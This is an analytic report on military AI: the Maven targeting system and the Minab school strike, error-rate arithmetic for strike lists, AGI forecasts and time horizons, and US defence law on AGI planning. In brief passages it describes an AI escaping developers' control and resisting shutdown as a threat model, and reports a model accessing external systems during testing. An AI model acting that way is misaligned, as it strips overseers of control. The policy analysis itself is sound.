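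The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its findings, but had not done so by 26 November. The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment that the United States was at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the results in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

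### How much the AI's cognitive level mattered

On the public evidence, Maven's military effect came mostly from speed and from putting everything in one system, while the harm at Minab was mostly due to bad data and weak review. The AI's cognitive level seems to have mattered less in both cases.

Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times shows that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The current software may be much better. But by early 2024, before Maven included Claude, the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the Iraq cell with a hundredth of the staff, using computer vision from about the same period as those figures. A planner who waited for AI to match human perception, or to cover a broad range of mental abilities, would have missed this reduction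 in staff.

The corps achieved this partly by working around the software's weaknesses. Developers sat beside soldiers during exercises and updated the system every 90 days. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they worked together to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off. These practices largely determined whether the system was useful, but a general test of the model would not measure them.

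The Iran campaign is weaker evidence because AI was only one part of it. Manson points out that hitting 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". The United States also had a huge stock of weapons and a list of targets prepared in advance. Claude's contribution also cannot be separated from that of the rest of Maven.

Albergotti makes the best argument that a more capable AI would have made a difference. An AI that compared old and new satellite images, or searched the internet, might have noticed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. These checks could be valuable, and they don't require anything close to human intelligence. It might have been enough to block any target whose intelligence was older than a set limit until someone re-verified it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform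 already displayed the warning, and a more capable model would have added another alert that busy people would ignore.

Human-like judgement may matter more for strategy. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven could find the next target, but it could not work out whether hitting it would end the war. (The people in charge do not seem to have managed this either.)

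### Reliability as a threshold

In January 2026, before the war, Annett and Giordano (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that military advantage would increasingly come from control over the information that reaches commanders. They warned that this would make armed forces depend on the integrity of their data, and one of their concerns was that enemies would corrupt it. If the press accounts are right, the data used at Minab was out of date, and no enemy had tampered with it.

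A reliability threshold for targeting has to take account of volume. Let $N$ be the number of entries on a strike list, $p$ the share that are really civilian sites, and $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

$$E=N\,p\,(1-c)$$

If 1% of entries are wrong and review catches 90% of the errors, a list of 1,000 targets leads to one wrongful strike on average, and a list of 13,000 leads to 13. If hurried reviewers catch only 80%, the longer list leads to 26. These error rates are invented, but they show why matching human accuracy is too low a standard, because a system that is as accurate as the old staff and ten times as fast will make ten times as many mistakes a day.

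To bring the expected number of uncaught errors below one for 13,000 targets, review would have to catch more than 99.2% of the errors. Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. Two people who each catch 90% of errors together catch 99% if their mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same old map, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Albergotti makes a similar point about Minab, where reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

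The case therefore suggests that a threshold should cover the whole process, including the people. An old record should block a strike until somebody has checked the site against a separate, current source. Before a war, testers could plant errors in a practice target list, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and have the usual staff work through it at wartime speed. If they caught all of about 390 planted errors, the testers could be 95% confident that the true catch rate was above 99.2%. This holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the staff don't know which entries are part of the test.

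Such a test would not replace checks after real strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks nobody can say whether AI tools "are making things better or worse". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds that civilian harm increased in Somalia after the AI was introduced there in an early use of Project Maven, though other changes in the fighting could explain the rise. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school at Minab (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The military could have started checking the rest of its target list for similar errors that day.

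## The argument for planning before general intelligence arrives, and its critics

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, RAND vice president Jim Mitre (2025) argued that the United States should plan for AGI because its arrival is plausible and the consequences would be profound. He defined AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, but his opening example requires much less. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million computer programmers as capable as the top 1% of people.

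Such a model could be useless at everything except programming. On Google DeepMind's ladder it would be a narrow system at about the "exceptional" level, and its programming skill would do little to help it meet the criteria in the Metaculus question. The danger comes from the number of copies. In one eight-hour day, a million people do about 4,000 years of full-time work. How much of that work is useful depends on whether it can be split into separate tasks and who checks it. If each of a million copies reported one suspected software flaw a day, and a person needed an hour to check each report, checking them all would take 125,000 people working full-time.

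### Which of the five problems need AGI

This table lists Mitre's five problems, with a judgement about the least capable AI that could cause each one.

| Problem | Mitre's example or concern | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyber attack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind | Outstanding hacking ability, used on a large scale |
| Systemic shifts | A new balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or central and local command | Wide adoption of useful AI, much of it narrow |
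| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" that explains the steps to a dangerous weapon | Expert knowledge of one field and the ability to teach it |
| Artificial entities | An AI that breaks out of its developers' control and acts across the internet | Hacking and long-range planning; the extreme case may need AGI |
| Instability | A race that leads to an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack | Only a belief that a rival is close |

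Only the problem of artificial entities has a version that plausibly needs something like AGI, namely a system that resists every attempt to turn it off. Even on this problem, an unreleased OpenAI model has already accessed external systems during testing.

Narrow software is already causing systemic shifts. Even before Maven included a language model, it reduced the number of staff a targeting cell needed. Mitre himself notes that in past military innovations, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Instability can also arise without any new capability, because governments act on what they think a rival can do.

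The degree of capability still matters. Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system, but disabling all retaliation with a first strike is far harder, and nobody has shown that any model can do it. Each problem therefore has its own thresholds, and the worst cases may well arrive late in AI development.

### The argument from lead time

A fuller argument for planning early has three premises:

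1. AI acquires abilities that matter in war before it acquires the full range of human abilities.
2. Defence organisations take years to field a response.
3. The time between a clear warning and the military effect may be much shorter than that.

If all three are true, some of the response has to begin before the warning. The hacking and targeting cases support the premise that useful abilities come first. The hacking case also shows how short the warning can be, because OpenAI publicly warned about cyber ability only about four months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

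The best evidence on lead times comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) puts the average time to deliver a major capability at over 12 years. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes are delaying interim milestones without moving their delivery dates. The Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment should take five years.

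The Metaculus median for its stronger "general AI" question is 8 November 2030. If that is when the ability matters, a 12-year programme that starts in December 2026 would deliver about eight years late, in December 2038, and a five-year programme would deliver 13 months late. Even if the forecast is a decade too early, a 12-year programme would have to start by November 2028 to deliver on time.

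Those figures are for the most expensive weapons, and many responses to AI are much quicker. Maven's developers updated it every 90 days, and a headquarters can rehearse for the loss of its network within weeks. The premise that lead times are long is therefore strong for ships and aircraft but weak for software and training.

The argument also holds only if planners know enough to start on the right thing, a premise its supporters rarely state. GAO's evidence on this point is discouraging. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast route with immature technology, which hindered timely delivery. The US Army has tried three times in eight years to field an augmented-reality headset for close combat, and GAO reports that soldiers still have no operational version. The Army produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into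 storage.

GAO's remedy is to develop immature technology separately and begin a rapid programme only when the technology is ready. The lead-time argument is consistent with this if "starting early" means research, tests and contingency plans. It is a much weaker argument for ordering equipment now for a kind of AI that nobody has seen.

### METR's time horizons

How much warning planners will get depends partly on how fast AI is improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since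 2024.

The horizon is easy to mistake for the time a model can work unaided. In fact, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that can take this form:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has $h$ = 8 hours and $\beta$ = 1. It has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks that take people less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Staff who check a strike list would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

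METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR compares models with skilled newcomers, such as contractors who have never seen the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

Statisticians have found problems with the scale too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, the difficulty rose steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

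The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or eight months at the original pace.

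The pace of doubling makes a bigger difference. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which is about four years if each takes seven months but only 28 months if each takes four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure.

In May 2026, when METR added results for an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.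 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a military staff's work is closer to these tasks than to writing code that a computer can check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes extrapolation more harshly, comparing it with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses a general index of AI capability to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall but are still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

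Some of that gap may exist because some real requests are impossible. If 15% are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacks, is far ahead. His comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI could do in a headquarters next year.

### What the current forecasts are forecasts of

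The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario "AI 2027", bases its thresholds on what a company would choose to do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They had been using METR's time horizons to forecast this threshold, but they admit it is unclear what horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite one would.

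In the group's later update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a Superhuman AI Researcher. They place this threshold roughly where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

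The research threshold is intermediate because a system could pass it without being able to do logistics or diplomacy. The threshold for virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could pass the two thresholds within months of each other, so passing the first might give little warning of the second.

Their forecasts have moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. As recently as August, he was the most bullish of the group, and even he saw only an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

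The biggest reason for November's change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, which had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model.

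Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A defence ministry without access to the company would have to take an important forecast largely on trust.

The forecasting group Sentinel has a similar date for a different threshold, superhuman AI, which would usually mean something beyond AGI. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that Sentinel moved this date from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

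Past forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Experienced forecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. But benchmark scores and company revenue are easier to reach than a threshold for general ability, and the Metaculus forecasts of July 2023 put "weakly general" AI too early.

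A very early date also weakens the case for big equipment programmes. To deliver by the end of 2027, a 12-year programme had to start in 2015 and a five-year one in 2022. If the November forecast is right, measures that take months should therefore have priority. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier development, followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes laboratory security an urgent defence problem.

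### Proposals for preparation

Some of what Mitre proposes fits that timetable. He wants the national security community to understand the current technology, because private companies are developing it. He wants operators to experiment with it on suitable networks with enough computing power, and to look for routes to a wonder weapon. He also wants plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. None of this requires predicting when AGI will arrive. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on such systems.

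Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes more expensive measures. He expects AGI to make intelligence abundant, leaving factories, laboratories, test ranges and battlefield data as the scarce resources. For example, a brilliant aircraft design is of no use until there is a production line to build it.

The arithmetic supports him. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of a programme by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest alone, a programme that took time $T$ will take

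$$T'=T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right)$$

If design takes four years of a 12-year programme and AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.4 years. Even instant design would leave eight years of building and testing, so Lavelle's suggestion that innovation could take weeks depends on speeding up the physical work as well.

He proposes factories that can switch quickly between designs, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived equipment. The orders would keep the factories running, and frequent replacement would let forces adopt new designs sooner. He would fund this partly with money now spent on maintenance. Drones and robotic vehicles could come first, so the hardware is ready when better software arrives.

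Factories and test ranges would be useful even if AI improved slowly, so they are good choices when the arrival date of general intelligence is so uncertain. The drone plan is riskier because an army could make thousands of a product that does not yet work, as in GAO's headset example, though each mistake would waste less money with cheap drones.

Lavelle also wants every military platform to have a satellite link that can send all its data to an American data centre within seconds. He cites the P-51 Mustang of the Second World War, which became a success only after pilots reported its poor range and performance at altitude and engineers gave it a new engine. The example supports collecting feedback from the front, though not necessarily within seconds. Relying on one distant data centre also gives the enemy an obvious link to jam, so units would need software that still works when the connection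 fails.

### Vague definitions and motivated hype

Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech makes the most sweeping criticism in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a 2025 essay for Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He complains that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life, and he thinks many accounts of its effects contradict themselves. In a book by Henry Kissinger and others, he finds claims that AI will bring both order and instability, and that it will make leaders distrust their best intelligence while machines kill with little uncertainty. Such accounts can justify any policy, because anything follows from a contradiction.

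Lindsay also points to incentives, since AI companies need investors, and defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from the prospect that China or Russia will win a race. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero because he thinks the idea rests on a misunderstanding of human intelligence. Machines can observe, predict and act, but people still supply the values and purposes that guide military decisions. More automation may make armed forces depend more on people.

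His list of more ordinary dangers includes overconfidence in automated systems, long wars that AI fails to win, officers who can no longer think or write without a machine, and spending too much on AI and too little on people. The war with Iran offers some support for these concerns, since fast targeting neither prevented the error at Minab nor ended the war.

The essay is much weaker, though, as a reply to planning for intermediate thresholds. Lindsay's estimate applies to a single system that exceeds people in all areas, and he accepts that AI will beat them at many specific tasks. Mythos Preview found flaws in software without needing values or purposes of its own.

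Suppose a preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss if a certain AI ability appeared. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that ability appearing is above 1%. If the chance of AGI is near zero, a preparation useful only against AGI isn't worth its cost, but one useful against highly skilled automated hacking easily is. Lindsay's warning about incentives still applies, because an official who wants the money can always imagine a larger loss.

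*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, shares his doubts about definitions but draws a different conclusion. It argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late, even though nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it. It calls for humility instead of a contest between optimists and doomers.

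That attitude is sensible, but it doesn't tell a planner which precautions to take. Specific thresholds are more useful. An armed force doesn't need to define AGI to test whether a model can break into a copy of the force's logistics network.

### Limits on turning capability into results

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) supposes that AGI does arrive and argues that its military advantages would be real but easy to overstate.

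One reason is that a competent enemy avoids being predictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two equally good routes to guard, an attacker who can't see the coin will choose the unguarded one half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. Weisiger's example from history is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The plan relied on deception, but it was also a gamble, because a quicker Allied response could have cut off the German advance. An AGI might have found the best gamble available without making it safe. (It might also have found a third route, or a way to see the coin, which the simple example leaves out.)

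Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target, so the rate at which factories can replace it limits its effect. Lavelle makes a similar case for production capacity but expects far more from AGI.

Political results are even harder to achieve. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a nuclear state's core interests, since a single surviving missile might do intolerable damage. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that people who suspect AI propaganda may distrust even genuine messages and resist more fiercely.

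He regards cyber conflict as the most plausible area for a large AI advantage, but he expects defences such as disconnecting critical systems from outside networks to limit that advantage. Mythos Preview, which appeared less than five months later, confirmed his view of cyber conflict. It left open how much defences would help, because British testers couldn't establish whether it could attack well-defended systems.

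Weisiger also accepts that many of the benefits of speed would come well before AGI, and that the gap between forces that use AI well and those that don't would grow. Those concessions support planning for intermediate thresholds. A country can reasonably worry about an opponent that processes targets with a hundredth of the staff, even if that opponent's AI is not a perfect strategist. His argument counts mainly against racing to be first, because he expects the advantage to be fairly small.

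### Chinese and American military views

Weisiger argues that AGI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how quickly it will change war. Some military writers in China and the United States already expect drastic change.

On 21 January 2025, two months before Mitre's testimony, the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, published an essay on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. They write that cyber weapons proved somewhat overrated, but they expect AGI to speed up science as well as improve existing weapons.

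Rong and Hu think that AGI would reduce miscalculation, a common cause of war, but that better predictions could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first. They also see a dilemma for deterrence, because a state loses much of the deterrent effect unless it lets AGI fire weapons, which would hand decisions about life and death to a machine. They agree with Lindsay that human values remain central to war, but conclude that China must learn to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI.

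An essay in an official newspaper is not government policy. Chinese military writing has since turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models, and most foreign analysts think Beijing cares more about spreading existing AI through the economy than about building AGI. But fear alone can cause the instability Mitre describes, and two teachers at the university that trains China's senior commanders have described that fear clearly.

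Zweibelson (2026) goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press. He argues that ordinary military frameworks can't contain AGI, and urges the "Free World" to win the race for it while averting the dangers the winner would face. He is answering people who assume that AI will remain a tool under human control. His best argument is that once one system can write a doctoral thesis as good as a person's, a thousand copies can write a thousand. Mitre's example of a million programmers rests on the same reasoning, which applies to systems well below AGI.

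The rest of Zweibelson's case relies heavily on an analogy with the step from atomic to thermonuclear bombs. He also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, which is the kind of vagueness Lindsay criticizes. If both sides adopt his view that the race is a contest for survival, each has a stronger motive to attack before the other finishes.

Some preparations give a rival more reason to strike first than others. A country that repairs its networks and practices operating without them gives a rival little cause for alarm, but building a cyber weapon to disable all of the rival's means of retaliation creates the motive that Rong and Hu describe.

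## The US law requiring the Pentagon to plan for systems that approach AGI

On 18 December 2025, nine months after Mitre's testimony, Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 made planning for AGI a legal duty for the Pentagon. The NDAA is the annual law on defence policy. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the research group LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version.

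### The committee and its duties

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other named members are the second-in-command of each military service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. The list omits the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons, and the commanders who would use these systems in combat, though the secretary can add representatives of other parts of the Pentagon.

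The committee has six duties:

| | What the committee must do | Names AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks | Yes |
| 2 | Analyse forecasts for AI models and for technologies that could lead to AGI, such as agents and new chip designs | Yes |
| 3 | Assess where adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine are heading | Yes |
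| 4 | Analyse what happens when the Pentagon puts "advanced or general purpose" AI into its networks, including the effect on future commanders | No |
| 5 | Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, ways for people to override it, resource needs and measurable goals | No |
| 6 | Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it | Yes |

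The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The arrangement ends on 31 December 2027. If Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is right, the systems the committee must plan for may arrive at about that time.

The first duty applies to systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the law gives no date for the comparison. If the date is December 2025, the policy already covers Claude Mythos Preview and many later models. If it is whenever someone reads the law, the policy stops covering a system as soon as anyone builds it, so the duty to govern its adoption makes no sense. The December 2025 reading is surely better, but it means the committee is now planning partly for systems that companies already sell.

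### A trial reading of "approach or achieve"

Section 1535 covers systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but does not define AGI or set a threshold for approaching it. It defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to the 2019 defence act, and "innovation ecosystem", as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies.

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadlines and almost the same members as the enacted version. The bill defined AGI as AI systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. All five of the committee's duties concerned AGI. The enacted version covers advanced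 AI more generally and does not define AGI.

Whether a system counts as AGI under the Rounds definition depends partly on what "most" means. A hypothetical system, Osprey, beats the median skilled adult on eight of ten abilities. If matching human intelligence means reaching that median, Osprey is AGI if "most" means more than half, but falls one ability short if it means at least 90%. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained the bill using IBM's definition, which requires human-level ability across any task and would leave Osprey two abilities short.

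The word "approach" makes these disagreements matter less, because a system one or two abilities short of AGI is presumably approaching it. The law would therefore cover Osprey under all three definitions. It is much less clear whether it would cover a system that reaches the median on only four abilities.

The Rounds definition leaves other choices open. "Potential" might refer to what a model can do with better prompts and tools, or to what it could do after another year of training, which would include far weaker models. "Human intelligence" could be that of an ordinary adult or an expert. The exclusion of narrow systems also depends on what their designers intended. It would exempt a program built only for hacking but not Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, even if both did the same damage.

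"Approach" could also refer to time, which is probably the more useful meaning for a planner. A system with half of the human abilities might be a year away from AGI if it is good at AI research, while one with nine-tenths might be stuck for a decade on the last tenth. The committee could decide that AI is approaching AGI once AGI is expected to arrive before the Pentagon could field a response. The Pentagon has a five-year route for urgent equipment, and the Metaculus median for its stronger AGI question is 8 November 2030. On those figures, AI passed that point in November 2025, a month before the law took effect.

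The lack of a definition matters little for the fourth and fifth duties, since current frontier models are already general-purpose. It matters more for the third, because officials assessing an adversary's "pursuit" of AGI need to know what to look for. A foreign laboratory trying to build an excellent hacking model would not be pursuing AGI under any of these definitions, though the broader wording about adversaries' AI capabilities would still cover it. Because the fifth duty requires measurable goals, the committee could avoid the problem by setting goals for particular military tasks, which it could measure without deciding what AGI is.

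### What is known of the committee's work

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. Nothing published since then seems to show either. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce these things, so the lack of public information is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

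Congress showed some early interest. In a letter of 3 March, published by his office as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He also suggested questions for the committee about how well the United States can predict what Chinese models will be able to do before their release, whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side gains a lasting lead, and whether power use, cooling or chip purchases would reveal that China was training a model in a secret data centre. None of these questions depends on an agreed definition of AGI, and the one about AI research concerns an intermediate threshold.

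The committee's design may limit how much it can do. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will pass the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report is due. But the LawAI commentary also notes that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. It recommends that Congress keep asking questions during the 11 months between the report and the committee's end, when the law requires only quarterly meetings.

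### Section 1533 and the testing of models in use

Another part of the same law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), deals with AI that the Pentagon already uses. It orders the Pentagon to create a team led by the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models that the Pentagon might buy.

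The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of the model's final use. This is a better principle than judging how closely a model resembles human thought, because the same model needs much less testing to draft letters than to check a strike list. But Congress set no pass marks, and Basumallik and colleagues note that it left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They have some sympathy with the decision not to set pass marks, since any written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change.

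The deadlines of the two sections fit together badly:

| Deadline | What is due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Steering committee set up | 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team set up | 1533 |
| 1 January 2027 | Organisations chosen to lead on particular uses of AI | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework finished | 1533 |
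| 31 December 2027 | Steering committee ends | 1535 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major AI systems finished | 1533 |
| 31 December 2030 | Assessment team ends | 1533 |

The steering committee's report on how to evaluate future AI is due four months before the team's method for evaluating current AI. The committee dissolves the day before the assessments are due.

AI models change much faster than the law's schedule. OpenAI, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, went from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The law allows about 17 and a half months from enactment to a finished framework, and about 24 and a half to finished assessments. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold by the first date and elevenfold by the second. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 21-fold and 70-fold. Those horizons are a poor guide to military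 work, but an assessment of a 2025 model would reveal little about the models its users have in 2028.

A slow framework can still be useful if it sets out how to test models, because the same procedure can apply to each new one. The law requires the framework to specify time periods for validating models. The team could use that requirement to make an assessment expire whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

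Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying frontier AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight technology companies agreed in May to put frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, 13 months before the framework is due. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days, until early October, to update its procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how the update would fit with the team's guidelines. They also quote the words "speed wins" from a January memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

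Only "major" AI systems need an assessment by 2028. A major system must, among other things, have at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon, and the definition excludes systems used solely for research or testing. The user minimum keeps the work manageable, but it is based on how many people use a system rather than what the system can do. An AI that 5,000 clerks use to search personnel rules could count as major, while one that 40 specialists use to break into enemy networks could not. Basumallik and colleagues likewise suggest that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

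### Proposals since the law passed

Representative Pat Harrigan's proposal would go furthest in helping the Pentagon plan for AGI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The initiative would include a unit to monitor Chinese progress towards AGI continuously and write a classified assessment of China's military AI at least once a year. It would also run wargames, plan the government's response to an AI crisis and study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project.

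The amendment would also require the Pentagon to define "tiers" of AGI, emphasizing the abilities that matter most for national security, including those related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations, strategic deception, and AI research. These tiers would resemble Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, but would be based on danger instead of percentiles of human performance. Intelligence agencies and procurement offices would then have specific abilities to look for in systems below full AGI.

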